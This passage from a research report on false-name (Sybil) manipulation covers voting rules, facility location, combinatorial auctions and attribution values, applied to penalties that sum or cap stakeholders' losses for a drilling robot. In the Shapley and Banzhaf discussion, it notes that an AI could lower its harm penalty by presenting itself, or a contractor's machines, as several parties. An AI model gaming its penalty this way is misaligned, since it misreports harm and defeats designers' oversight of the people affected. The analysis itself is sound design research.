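Removing repeated ballots one at a time therefore never changes the result. Such a rule can respond to which rankings are present among the voters, but never to how many people hold each one. With three options there are six possible rankings and so 63 possible non-empty sets of them. An election with a million voters can tell the rule no more than which of those 63 sets it has received. (A sum of losses, by contrast, depends on exactly the kind of count that this excludes, though a penalty is not a vote.)

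The outcome doesn't depend on the voters' names either. If a new name casts the same ballot as Ana, the outcome stays the same. It also stays the same if Ana's name is then removed, because her ballot is still there under the new name. Bonifacio and Fioravanti conclude that false-name-proofness and participation together imply anonymity, which most earlier work had assumed.

The same reasoning explains why no one can improve on the unanimity rule for two options. Let $P(a,b)$ be the chance that day work wins with $a$ votes for day and $b$ for night. False-name-proofness stops a second day vote from raising this chance, and participation stops it from lowering it, so $P(2,b) = P(1,b)$. The same holds for further votes on either side. Hence $P(100,1) = P(1,1)$, and a neutral rule must set $P(1,1)$ to one half. Wagman and Conitzer prove in general that when names are free, no neutral rule with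 both properties ever gives the majority's option a better chance than the unanimity rule does.

### Why a rule without chance cannot be neutral

Conitzer's rules use randomness to stay neutral. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no deterministic rule can satisfy false-name-proofness, participation and neutrality together when voters may rank the alternatives in any order.

The conflict already appears with one vote for day and one for night. The rule has to pick a winner, say day. If the two voters swap ballots, day still wins because the rule is anonymous. But swapping the ballots has the same effect as swapping the labels "day" and "night", so a neutral rule would have to pick night.

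Suppose three voters rank three options, from best to worst, as $ABC$, $BCA$ and $CAB$. Renaming $A$ as $B$, $B$ as $C$ and $C$ as $A$ gives the same three ballots in a different order, so an anonymous rule must pick the same winner as before. But neutrality requires the winner's name to change too, which is a contradiction. The same construction works for any larger number of options.

### Repeating a ballot and varying it

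Bonifacio and Fioravanti's condition is weaker than Conitzer's. It protects only against a voter who casts the same ballot more than once, while Conitzer's also protects against extra ballots that differ from the voter's own. Their neutrality result rules out neutral rules even when the designer requires only the weaker condition, so it doesn't follow directly from Conitzer's theorem.

One rule goes down a fixed list (day, night, weekend) and picks the first option that is anybody's favourite. It satisfies the weak version but fails the strong one. Suppose Ben's favourite is night work, while Ana likes weekend work best, then day, then night. Night wins because it comes before weekend on the list, and it still wins if Ana votes for weekends under fifty names. But if she adds one name whose favourite is day work, day wins, and she prefers that to night.

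Ana could have got the same result by voting for day under her only name, so here the extra name gives her nothing that a lie would not. Fioravanti and Massó (2024) prove in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences* that any anonymous rule that satisfies participation and the strong version is also strategy-proof. Suppose Ana votes honestly and then casts a dishonest ballot under a second name. By the strong version, the second ballot gains her nothing. By participation, removing her honest ballot gains her nothing either. Only the dishonest ballot is then left, so lying under one name cannot have helped her.

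This makes the strong version very restrictive, because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem covers rules that don't use chance and that allow each of three or more options to win. If voters may have any preferences, the only strategy-proof rules of this kind are dictatorships, which follow one fixed voter and are therefore not anonymous when there are two or more voters. So no rule without chance can satisfy participation, anonymity and the strong version while also making it possible for every option to win, whatever the number of voters. The weak version still allows rules like the fixed list, provided the designer can accept dishonest ballots and a built-in order of priority.

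### Rules that favour one answer in advance

A designer who gives up neutrality can use some simple rules to choose between two options. For example, night work could go ahead only if every voter supports it, so one vote for day work stops it. Extra names don't help Ana, whose first vote already blocks night work, or Ben, who can't outweigh her vote with any number of his own. The designer has to decide beforehand which option a single vote can secure.

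Fioravanti and Massó studied this for votes that choose a set of items from a list, such as improvements to the courtyard. They assume that preferences are separable, meaning that adding an item a voter likes always makes the set better for that voter, and adding one the voter dislikes always makes it worse. They also require that every possible set can win. Under these conditions, a rule is false-name-proof and strategy-proof if and only if it decides each item separately in one of two ways:

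- Quota one: the item goes through if at least one person votes for it.
- Unanimous quota: the item goes through only if everybody votes for it.

The choice between the two can differ from item to item, but for each item it must be the same for every number of voters. A rule that treats all items alike must use the same one for every item. Participation follows automatically, and in this setting the same rules satisfy the weak and strong versions of false-name-proofness.

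Any quota rule between requiring one vote and requiring everyone's can be manipulated with extra names. Suppose a rule requires all three votes when there are three voters, but still only three when there are four. Two supporters out of three fail, so one of them adds a name, and three out of four succeed. Opponents can exploit a quota that rises with the number of voters. If one vote is enough among five voters but six voters need two, an opponent can defeat a lone supporter by registering a sixth name.

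Fioravanti and Massó describe these rules as neither appealing nor reasonable, especially for large groups, where unanimity is very unlikely. Under quota one, any voter can impose an item on everyone, and under the unanimous quota, any voter can veto it.

Dropping strategy-proofness allows rules that look more like majority voting. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe one that discards duplicate wish lists and accepts an item if it appears on more than half of the distinct ones. With separable preferences, this rule satisfies participation and the weak version of false-name-proofness. But a voter can still manipulate it by submitting a different list under a second name. Suppose Ana wants only a bench, while Ben and Chen want nothing. The bench is on one of the two distinct lists, which is not more than half, so it is rejected. If Ana adds a second name that asks for a bench and a lamp, the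 bench is on two of the three distinct lists and the lamp on one, so Ana gets only the bench.

Separability of preferences matters too. Consider a hiring committee whose members would rather hire either of two candidates than neither, but would least like to hire both. Under quota one, where a single vote is enough to hire a candidate, a member may do better to abstain. If a colleague has already voted for the second candidate, the member's vote for the first means that both are hired. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that, once voters may have any preferences over sets, no rule that treats the items alike, uses only each voter's favourite set and allows every set to win can satisfy both participation and weak false-name-proofness.

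A milder way of favouring one answer is to require a larger majority to change the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues that aims to stop fake voters from changing the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, while still letting genuine voters change it against the will of the fakes. The second aim is achievable as long as fakes make up no more than about a third of the electorate.

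Arithmetic worked out here for the case where everybody votes gives the same limit. If fakes cast a quarter of all votes, a change that only half of the genuine voters support could still collect 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of the votes, so the rule should demand more than that. If all the genuine voters want a change, they have 75% and can pass it. When fakes cast a third of the votes, both figures are 66.7%, so no threshold can block the first change and still let genuine voters pass the second. An extra name can still tip a close vote under such a rule, so the rule limits the damage from fakes but is not false-name-proof.

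### Options that lie on a line

The strongest impossibility results assume that voters can rank the options in any order, but some choices have more structure. If a street needs one bus stop, each resident might have a best spot and like other spots less the further away they are. Preferences that fall steadily on either side of one peak are called single-peaked. Without extra names, the median rule, which puts the stop at the middle one of the reported spots, is strategy-proof and minimises the total distance people have to walk.

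*False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) shows that the median rule fails when people can freely report under extra names. Suppose three people live at points 1, 2 and 3, so the median rule puts the stop at 2. If the person at 1 reports that location under three names, the reports are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the stop moves to 1.

They then identify every rule that is anonymous, false-name-proof and efficient and doesn't use chance. A rule is efficient if no other spot would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Each of these rules uses a point $\alpha$ fixed before anyone reports. If $\alpha$ lies between the lowest and highest reports, the stop goes at $\alpha$. Otherwise it goes at the report closest to $\alpha$. The three residents get a stop at 2.5 if $\alpha = 2.5$ and at 3 if $\alpha = 10$.

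Once a person has reported honestly, extra names can only widen the range of reports, which either leaves the stop where it is or moves it closer to $\alpha$. Neither helps the person, because the stop is already at their own spot or on the $\alpha$ side of it.

These rules are far more useful than a coin flip, since the outcome depends on where people live and always stays within the range they report. But they ignore how many people live at each spot. Because repeated reports have no effect, the stop goes in the same place whether 99 people live at 0 and one at 1, or one lives at 0 and 99 at 1. Wherever it is, the total walking distance is 50 or more in at least one of these cases, when the best possible is 1. Todo and colleagues prove that the worst-case ratio between the total distance and the best possible total must grow in proportion to the number of people, even for rules that use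 chance.

If the designer cares instead about the longest walk anybody has to make, the best rule without chance can make that walk up to twice as long as necessary, whether the rule must be false-name-proof or only strategy-proof. The longest walk depends only on the people at the two ends of the street, not on how many others live near them, just as copying entries in a list of losses never changes the maximum.

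The same kind of rule works on a road network that branches without forming loops. The designer fixes a point in advance, and the stop goes at the efficient location nearest to it. In *Mechanism Design with Uncertainty*, Todo mentions that researchers call these target rules. Todo also describes later work on which more complicated networks, such as grids and cycles, have any rule that is both efficient and false-name-proof.

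## What auctions show about the cost of resisting extra names

The voting rules above involve no payments. An auction can charge every name that wins something, and a suitable charge can make extra names unprofitable. But auctions that do this lose part of the value the sale could have produced, sometimes most of it, and some economists and computer scientists have concluded that tolerating the manipulation is better.

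### The Vickrey auction and the split bid

When one item is for sale, a Vickrey auction gives it to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. Bidding honestly is safe, because the winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won. The generalised Vickrey auction, also called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, sells several items at once and lets people bid on bundles. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner again pays the smallest amount that would have won the same items. Yokoo and colleagues write this payment as the loss that a bidder's participation causes the other bidders. It therefore resembles a side-effect penalty whose baseline is the auction without that bidder.

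When each person uses one name, the auction is strategy-proof and always efficient, meaning the items go where they are worth most. Conitzer and Yokoo show how it fails when one person can use two names. A rival bids 100 for items A and B together and nothing for either alone. Another bidder values the pair at 80 and has no use for a single item.

| | Bids against the rival's 100 | Winner | Total payment | True value of the result |
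|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name | 80 for A and B together | Rival | 80 | 100 |
| Two names | 80 for A, and 80 for B | The two names | 20 + 20 = 40 | 80 |

Without the name that wins A, the rival would have won with 100. With it, the other participants get 80, all of it on the name that wins B. The loss to others is 20, so the name that wins A pays 20, and the same holds for the name that wins B. Each name's baseline already includes the other name's bid, so together they displace a bid of 100 and pay only 40.

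Higher bids make this worse. If the two names bid 100 each, removing either one still leaves the others with winning bids totaling 100, so both names pay nothing. Someone who values the pair at 1 could then take it from a rival who values it at 100. The rival can't usefully respond, because outbidding the two names would cost 200. This extension of the example was worked out for this report.

Sometimes the manipulation changes only the payment. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and a rival offers 12 for the pair. The bidder wins both items and pays 12 under one name, but only 5 for each under two names. The items still go to the bidder who values them most, and the seller receives 2 less.

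A bidder can also abandon a name after the auction. Suppose one bidder offers 100 for A and B together, another offers 40 for A, and a third values B at 20. The third bidder loses if she bids honestly. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, she instead bids 100 for A under one name and 60 for B under another. The first name owes 40 and the second owes nothing. She then abandons the first name without paying and keeps B for free. A goes unsold, so the result is worth 20 instead of a possible 100. The usual definition of false-name-proofness doesn't cover this trick, though most of the standard false-name-proof auctions resist it.

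### Why an efficient auction cannot be false-name-proof

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction is both false-name-proof and always efficient. Their proof uses general values, and the numbers below are an example made up for this report to fit the proof.

1. One bidder wants only A and values it at 10. A second wants only B and values it at 10. A third offers 12 for the pair. An efficient auction gives A and B to the first two bidders.
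2. The first bidder would still win after claiming any value above 2, because 2 + 10 = 12. So the price of A can be at most about 2. If it were higher, the bidder could claim a little over 2 and pay less. The same goes for the price of B.
3. Now a single bidder values each item at 10 and faces the same offer of 12 for the pair. This bidder could pose as the two bidders of step 1 and get both items for about 4. If extra names are to bring no gain, the auction must sell the pair for about 4 to one name as well.
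4. Finally, a bidder values each item at 5, so the pair is worth 10 and should go to the rival at 12. By claiming 10 for each item, this bidder gets the pair for about 4 and gains about 6 by lying.

An auction that prevents this lie must therefore, in some cases, allow either a profitable split or an inefficient outcome. Conitzer and Yokoo note that the result extends to auctions in which bidders do something more elaborate than report their values, because any such auction that works has an equivalent in which they only report their values.

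The generalised Vickrey auction is safe in some settings. Let $U(Y)$ be the largest total value that a group of bidders $Y$ can get from the items. Suppose one person holds names 1 and 2, and switches to a single name that reports the sum of the two bids. Yokoo and colleagues show that this person wins the same items and saves

$$U(Y \cup \{1\}) + U(Y \cup \{2\}) - U(Y) - U(Y \cup \{1,2\})$$

where $Y$ is everybody else. In the example of 100 against 80, this is 100 + 100 − 100 − 160 = −60, so a single name would pay 60 more. The auction is false-name-proof whenever the expression can never be negative, that is, whenever a newcomer adds no more to a large group of bidders than to a small one.

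A condition called submodularity guarantees this. It means, roughly, that extra items matter less to a group of bidders the more items the group already has. A group can violate the condition even when every member satisfies it, so checking each bidder separately is not enough. The condition does hold if every bidder meets a stricter requirement called gross substitutes, which means that a bidder never drops an item whose price has stayed the same when other items become more expensive. Bidders meet this requirement, for example, in a sale of identical units where each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that submodularity is of limited use, because sellers often run bundle auctions because items are worth more together.

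### What false-name-proof auctions give up

The Set mechanism is the simplest false-name-proof auction. It sells everything as one lot to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. There is only one winner, so an extra bid can raise the price but never lower it.

The Minimal Bundle mechanism gives the top bidder only the items that this bidder needs, then turns to the next-highest bidder whose items are still free, and so on. A winner pays the highest value that any other bidder places on a bundle overlapping the winner's own. Conitzer and Yokoo illustrate it with five bidders who each want one particular bundle:

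| Bidder | Bundle | Value | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 100 | wins | 70 |
| 2 | C and D | 80 | wins | 70 |
| 3 | B and D | 70 | loses | 0 |
| 4 | C | 60 | loses | 0 |
| 5 | A | 50 | loses | 0 |

Bidder 3's claim overlaps both winning bundles and sets both prices. If bidder 1 bought A and B under separate names, it would pay 50 for one and 70 for the other, a total of 120 instead of 70. The result is worth 180, the highest possible here, while the Set mechanism would sell all four items to bidder 1, a result worth only 100.

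How much can such an auction lose in bad cases? Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, measure the value an auction achieves as a fraction of the best possible value and take the lowest fraction over all possible bids. They prove that with $m$ different items and at least $m+1$ bidders, this worst-case ratio is at most

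$$\frac{2}{m+1}$$

for every false-name-proof auction that uses no chance, treats items symmetrically in its prices, and satisfies one further condition. If a bidder is winning everything and the seller adds an item that only this bidder wants, the bidder must still win everything. The bound holds even if every bidder wants just one particular bundle.

A two-item example shows where the bound comes from. Bidder 0 offers 100 for items A and B together, bidder 1 offers 99 for A, and bidder 2 offers 49 for B. Giving the items to bidders 1 and 2 would yield 148, but the auction has to give both to bidder 0.

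- When bidder 1 faces bidder 0 alone, bidder 0 has to win. This follows from strategy-proofness and the further condition, as long as the auction's worst-case ratio is above zero.
- If bidder 2's arrival let bidder 1 win A while B went elsewhere or nowhere, then bidder 1 could invent bidder 2.
- If bidder 2 wins B with an offer of 49, the price of B is at most 49, and stays so when bidder 2 offers 99. By symmetry, A then also costs at most 49. So a lone bidder 1 could invent a second bidder offering 99 for B, get both items for at most 98, and gain at least 1 on A alone.

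With nine items, the same construction has one bidder offering 100 for all nine, one offering 99 for a single item, and eight offering 49 for one item each. The auction achieves a total value of 100 when nearly 500 was available.

The Set mechanism's ratio is $1/m$. The Minimal Bundle mechanism also has a ratio of $1/m$ when each bidder wants one particular bundle, but its ratio falls to zero for bidders with more varied preferences. Iwasaki and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive reserve price auction, which compares the highest offer for the whole lot with twice the second-highest offer for a single item. If the lot offer is at least as large, the lot bidder wins everything. Otherwise the two highest single-item bidders get one item each, and the seller keeps the rest. With a lot offer of 5 and single-item offers of 4 and 3, the single-item bidders win and pay 2.5 each. If the lower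 single-item offer is 2, the lot bidder wins and pays 4. This auction's ratio is exactly $2/(m+1)$ for bidders who want one bundle each, even though it never has more than two winners.

### The case for tolerating some manipulation

A seller who wants an efficient result may not mind false names if the result stays good. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, argue on these grounds for keeping the generalised Vickrey auction. They measure complementarity with a number $\alpha \ge 1$. An item adds at most $\alpha$ times as much value to a bidder's collection as it would if the bidder held fewer of those items. If holding more items never makes another item more valuable, $\alpha$ is 1.

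They prove that the auction keeps at least

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

of the best possible value at any Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own bids. The guarantee holds however many bidders use false names, provided that all true values and all bids respect the limit $\alpha$ and nobody bids in a way that risks a loss. If only one bidder uses false names, that bidder's bids need not satisfy either condition. The result is nearly tight, since there are cases in which the auction keeps no more than $1/\alpha$.

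In their broadband example, $\alpha = 7$. A company called Dodgers values either of two licences at $1 billion and the pair at $8 billion, so the second licence adds seven times as much as the first. A company called Horizon needs only one licence, which it values at $4 billion. By bidding under two false names, Horizon wins both licences for $2 billion in total. This allocation produces $4 billion of value, half of the best possible, while the theorem guarantees only an eighth.

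Comparing $1/(1+\alpha)$ directly with the bound of Iwasaki and colleagues would be misleading, because their worst case includes a bidder who wants everything or nothing, and no finite $\alpha$ describes such a bidder. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta provide a fairer comparison. They observe that all the false-name-proof auctions known at the time can fall to $1/m$ with $m$ items, even when bidders add up the values of their items. With $\alpha = 1$, the Vickrey auction keeps at least half, while those auctions can fall to a tenth with ten items. With $\alpha = 7$, it guarantees an eighth, which is better than $1/m$ only when there are more than eight items.

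The argument fails without a limit on complementarity. In the version of the first example where two names bid 100 each and pay nothing, the result can be worth 1% of the best possible or less, and neither side can gain by changing its bids. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (Gafni and Tennenholtz, 2022) gives another example with arbitrarily low efficiency, in which bidders' values are less extreme than all-or-nothing.

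### Bidders who do not know the other bids

These attacks depend on knowing the rival's bid. If a third bidder offered 70 for A and 70 for B, the two names that bid 80 each would pay 140 in total for a pair worth 80 to their controller. Gafni and Tennenholtz study very cautious bidders, who compare two ways of bidding only in situations where the payoffs differ and choose the one whose worst payoff there is better. If all bidders act like this, the generalised Vickrey auction reaches the best possible value despite false names, whatever the bidders' preferences. The proof requires bids in fixed steps, and Gafni and Tennenholtz give a counterexample for bids that can be any amount.

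A less extreme assumption is that bidders know how likely various rival bids are. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) considers two identical items and bidders who each want either one item or both. Suppose a bidder wants both and values them at 0.5 each. If a rival offers 0.8 for the pair, the bidder pays 0.8 under one name and 0.6 under two. If the rival instead offers 0.4 for one item, the bidder pays 0.4 under one name and 0.8 under two, because the bidder pays for displacing the same bid once under each name.

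Bidding under several names becomes less attractive as rivals become more likely to want single items. With two bidders, honest bidding under one name is an equilibrium whenever the chance that a bidder wants only one item is at least 2/3, whatever the distribution of values. With three or more bidders, no probability below 1 guarantees this for every distribution. Suppose you want one item, which you value at 1, and at least two rivals each offer 0.6 per item. If all of them want pairs, an honest bid of 1 loses to 1.2. A second name offering 0.5 for the other item raises your total to 1.5, so you win both items for 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. If at least one rival wants a single item, the extra name changes nothing, so you lose nothing by trying it.

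Honest bidding does better under more ordinary distributions. In the cases that Gafni and colleagues fully checked by computer algebra, it was an equilibrium once the chance of wanting a single item reached one half, and often when that chance was lower. The threshold tended to rise with the number of bidders, so more competition did not help.

A recent result relies on a limit on money rather than on assumptions about what bidders know. It concerns the adaptive clinching auction, which is designed for bidders with fixed budgets. The price rises steadily, and a bidder secures part of the supply as soon as the others' remaining demand no longer covers it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design*, prove that no bidder gains by splitting into any finite number of names, whatever values those names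 report, as long as their declared budgets add up to no more than the bidder's real budget. The auctioneer can enforce this limit by holding the declared money in escrow, so that a bidder can divide a budget among several names but can't declare the same money twice.

### Sharing out a harm that needs two causes

Splitting into several names can also increase a party's share of something produced jointly, as in the earlier network example with the Shapley value. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* gives a simpler example with two data providers, A and B, whose data have a value of 1 together and none separately. If they arrive in random order, whoever comes last adds the whole value, and each is last half the time, so each gets 1/2. If A divides its data between two names so that all three datasets are necessary, each name arrives last a third of the time and gets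 1/3, so A gets 2/3 in total.

A gets $k/(k+1)$ with $k$ names, or 90% with nine. If $n$ parties are all necessary and one of them splits into $k$ names, its share is multiplied by $nk/(n+k-1)$. So no rule can give every reported name its exact Shapley value and also be false-name-proof, even when each group's value is either 0 or 1. The paper avoids this result with its grouping method.

The same arithmetic applies to a harm that arises only jointly, except that each party now wants a smaller share. In an example worked out for this report, Ana sleeps through the robot's drill alone and a contractor's fan alone, but the two together wake her and do 6 units of harm. If the robot's penalty is its Shapley share of that harm, the penalty is 3. If the robot counts as two machines, a drill and a dust extractor, and all three noises are necessary to wake her, its penalty rises to 4. An AI would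 therefore avoid splitting itself and would gain by listing the contractor's fan as two machines, which cuts its own penalty to 2.

Another method of sharing, the Banzhaf value, gives equal weight to every possible group of other parties. In the data example, a provider with $k$ names receives $k/2^k$ in total. This is 1/2 for one or two names and less for three or more, so splitting never increases the total. When the parties share the blame for a harm, the same rule can encourage splitting, because a smaller total means a smaller charge. The robot would lower its charge from 3 to about 0.94 by appearing as five necessary machines.

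### At most k names, or n people

Choosing between a penalty that sums stakeholders' losses and one that uses only the largest loss is like choosing between the Vickrey auction and a false-name-proof one. Listing the same stakeholder more than once distorts the sum but not the maximum. However, penalizing only the largest loss performs badly when judged by total loss, even if the list of stakeholders is perfect. The comparison below is this report's own.

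Suppose the register lists every affected person under at least one name and at most $k$ names, and each record shows that person's full loss. Nobody on the list is invented, and the task reward is the same for every act. Let $T(a)$ be the true total loss from act $a$, and let $S(a)$ be the total on the register, so that $T(a) \le S(a) \le k\,T(a)$. The robot picks the act $a^*$ with the smallest $S$. If $b$ is the act with the smallest true total, then

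$$T(a^*) \le S(a^*) \le S(b) \le k\,T(b)$$

The chosen act therefore does at most $k$ times as much harm as the least harmful one, and it can come close to that limit. If Ana is on the register twice and would lose 10 at night, while Ben is on it once and would lose 19 by day, the registered losses total 20 for night and 19 for day, so the robot works by day. This does 1.9 times as much harm as working at night.

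Even without manipulation, minimizing the maximum loss can make the total loss much larger than necessary. In a building of 100 people, suppose night drilling causes one resident a loss of 5 and day drilling causes every resident a loss of 4.9. Minimizing the maximum leads to day drilling, for a total loss of 490 instead of 5. With $n$ people, the total can be almost $n$ times the least possible, but never more than $n$ times.

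| Penalty | Correct list | Replication, up to $k$ names each | Partition, up to $k$ names each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | $k$ | 1 |
| Maximum | $n$ | $n$ | $kn$ |
| Is anyone harmed at all? | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Each figure is the worst-case ratio of the total loss from the chosen act to the smallest possible total loss. The penalty in the last row resists both replication and partition, but its ratio has no upper limit because the penalty ignores the size of the harm.

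If each person can hold at most two or three names and an act can affect hundreds of people, the sum is much safer than the maximum when judged by total loss. The limit $k$ on names per person depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get an extra name. But total loss favors the sum. A designer who cares most about the worst-off person would compare the largest individual losses instead. By that measure, the maximum is optimal both with a correct list and under replication, while the sum can be up to $n$ times worse than optimal with a correct list and up to $kn$ times worse with replication.

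Two refinements help the sum further. If acts earn different task rewards $r$, a similar argument gives

$$r(a^*) - \beta\,T(a^*) \ge r(b) - k\beta\,T(b)$$

for every alternative $b$. In other words, the robot's true score is at least as good as the best score it could get if losses counted $k$ times as much. And if only one person has extra names, the added harm is at most $k-1$ times that person's own loss. In a large building this may be a small fraction of the total. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* has a related result for large markets where people trade bundles of goods: the gains from coordinating several names disappear as the market grows only if each controller's share of all names shrinks toward zero.

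### Payments that a penalty doesn't make

The false-name-proof auctions all work through prices. In the Minimal Bundle example, splitting costs bidder 1 an extra 50. A stakeholder penalty lowers a robot's reward, and no resident pays or receives anything. Ana pays nothing for her second record, so the Set and Minimal Bundle mechanisms have no direct counterpart here. The proof that no false-name-proof auction is always efficient doesn't carry over either, because it depends on what each bidder pays. The argument from caution also doesn't apply, because someone who bids under two names risks overpaying, while a resident with two records risks nothing.

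A designer could charge each name on the register for the loss its presence causes the others, as in a generalised Vickrey auction. If Ana overstates her loss as 9 under one name, the robot works by day and she owes the 8 that Ben and Chen lose. She avoids a loss of only 6, so the lie leaves her worse off. If she instead registers twice, with her true loss of 6 on each record, the robot also works by day. Removing either record would leave a loss of 6 from night work against 8 from day work, and the robot would work at night. Each record therefore owes 8 − 6 = 2. Ana pays 4 in total to avoid a loss of 6, so she gains 2. With three records she pays nothing, because removing any one still leaves 12 against 8 and the robot still works by day.

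## When an affected person appears as several

The prices that protect an auction from false names cannot protect a penalty, because Ana pays nothing for a second record. Voting is a closer comparison, because a ballot under an extra name is also free. In one simple case a penalty is a vote, and the voting theorems apply to it directly. In other cases the theorems apply only if one person can produce the evidence of a loss repeatedly, names are free, and the penalty favours neither act in advance.

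### A head count as a majority vote

Suppose the robot earns the same reward for drilling by day or by night, and each resident loses exactly 1 from one of the two. The robot picks the act that harms fewer names. Each name with a loss from night work then counts as a vote for day work, so the choice is a majority vote. Any other formula that turns the list into a choice is also a voting rule for two options.

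The limit Conitzer proved for voting with free names therefore applies to the robot too, by an argument made in this report. If a rule treats day and night alike, and no resident gains from a second record or does worse for being on the register, it can't give the less harmful act a better chance than the unanimity rule does. Applied to a penalty, the unanimity rule has the robot choose the act that harms nobody if there is exactly one such act, and otherwise toss a coin. If day work harms 100 residents and night work harms one, the robot harms 50.5 people on average, when it could harm one.

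When losses differ in size, the robot can avoid this problem if it measures them itself and compares the largest loss from each act. Copies of Ana's record never raise the largest loss. This rule treats day and night alike and requires a coin toss only for exact ties. If residents report their own losses, each has a reason to claim the highest figure the form allows. The largest losses then tie whenever both acts harm somebody, and the robot must toss a coin again.

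### Where the evidence comes from, and what a name costs

A resident has little chance to appear twice when a robot measures the noise in each bedroom, but more when the system relies on complaint forms, ratings or labelled examples. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, treats the people who label training data as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers. It recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging, such as Condorcet-consistent rules, which choose any option that beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote. Such rules may make lying harder, but a person who uses several names still gets several votes in each pairwise comparison.

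Leaving names out of the formula doesn't prevent this either. The basic penalty of Alamdari and colleagues uses probabilities over possible value functions, with no list of agents. If the designer estimates those probabilities from how often each kind of resident turns up, counting Ana twice raises the probability of her value function from 1/3 to 1/2. In the apartment building example, that is enough to move the drilling from night to day.

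The theorem assumes that extra names are free, which is true in some settings but not others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites findings from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 1.5 million accounts. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly one for every 88 agents. An AI that counted each account as a stakeholder would be counting something very easy to create. An apartment lease is much more expensive, and the theorem doesn't apply where each extra name has a cost.

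### Inaction as the favoured option

The remaining premise, that neither act is favoured, often fails because of the baseline. If the baseline is what would happen without the AI, every stakeholder's loss from inaction is zero by definition. In a choice between drilling and not drilling, every recorded loss then counts against drilling and none can count against leaving the wall alone. (With the initial state as the baseline, a burst pipe that the robot ignores can also cause recorded losses, and inaction loses this advantage.)

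Bonifacio and Fioravanti showed that no deterministic rule can be neutral and false-name-proof and also satisfy participation. If the designer accepts inaction as the default, the rule need not be neutral, and refraining whenever a loss is recorded under any name satisfies the other two conditions. This is the unanimous quota from voting, with harm in place of a vote against, so nobody gains from extra records.

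The equivalent penalty is a fixed amount for harming anyone, set above any task reward the AI could earn. If the penalty is smaller, the AI will go ahead with a harmful action whenever the reward exceeds it.

### One objection stops everything

Under the veto, the robot can do almost nothing in a large building. If each resident independently has a 1% chance of losing something from a given job, the chance that at least one of them loses is 63% with 100 residents and over 99% with 500. The size of the loss doesn't matter, so if repairing the boiler would restore heating to fifty apartments but wake Ana for a minute, the robot leaves the boiler alone. Under a sum, her minute would add a small amount to the penalty, and the robot would make the repair.

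The rule also gives no way to choose between two harmful acts. Suppose a gas leak forces the robot to drill today, either now or tonight. Drilling at either time harms somebody, so the veto rules out both. The designer could add a coin toss or a fixed order of preference, such as day before night, but neither depends on how many people each choice harms.

*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) studies voting rules between a majority and a veto. These rules add imaginary votes for the status quo, and the paper measures how well genuine voters can keep it (safety) and change it (liveness). In one example, three genuine voters face two fake ones. Under majority rule, the fakes need only one genuine vote to push a change through. If a change needs more than 90% of the votes, the fakes can't do this, but they can vote for the status quo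 and block a change that all three genuine voters want. Outvoting them would take 19 genuine votes.

When an affected person uses several names, the problem is liveness, meaning whether the AI can still act, because each extra name counts against acting. Giving extra weight to the status quo would make this worse. A designer could instead let the AI act as long as the share of names showing a loss stays below some threshold. The calculation for this case is new, but it uses the same elements.

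Suppose at most a share $\sigma$ of all names are fake. The AI should be able to act when no real person would lose, even if every fake name shows a loss, so the threshold for stopping it must be above $\sigma$. It should also stop when half the real people would lose. If fakes only show losses, at least half of all names then show a loss, so a suitable threshold exists whenever $\sigma$ is below one half. If fakes can also pose as unharmed people, the share of names showing a loss can fall to $(1-\sigma)/2$, so $\sigma$ must be below one third. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* reports the same limit for voting. A person can still gain from a second name when the share is close to the threshold, so the rule limits manipulation but is not false-name-proof.

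Low turnout makes these limits easier to reach. Meir and colleagues cite a 2006 budget vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. With 4,800 real participants, 2,400 fake ones would make up a third of the total but equal less than 4% of the eligible population. A stakeholder list drawn only from people who complain would have the same weakness.

### Who is entitled to a first name

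A false-name-proof rule removes the gain from using a second name, but it doesn't determine who should be counted. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (Todo, Okada and Yokoo, 2019) defines false-name-proofness by starting from the set of agents who take part and comparing what one of them gets with and without extra identities. That set includes anyone who turns up, and the participation property even guarantees that turning up never leaves them worse off.

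An invented person matters more under the veto than under a head count. If somebody adds an invented tenant, Dora, to a register of 100 residents, she is one name in 101 under a head count and changes the outcome only if it is close. Under the veto, her record alone stops the work. False-name-proof rules like this veto give a person all their influence through the first name, so an outsider has a stronger reason to obtain one.

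Bonifacio and Fioravanti mention a related case, in which a planner might decide to follow the views of a particular public figure on a platform such as X. If that person has no account, an impostor can open one and take over the influence. A rule against second names doesn't help, because the impostor holds only one.

Some cases involve no deception. A guest who stays in the building for one night really loses sleep, and so does someone who sublets a room without the landlord's knowledge. Whether the penalty should count them depends on whom the designer meant to protect, which can't be determined from their losses or the number of names.

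### Two names in a random dictatorship

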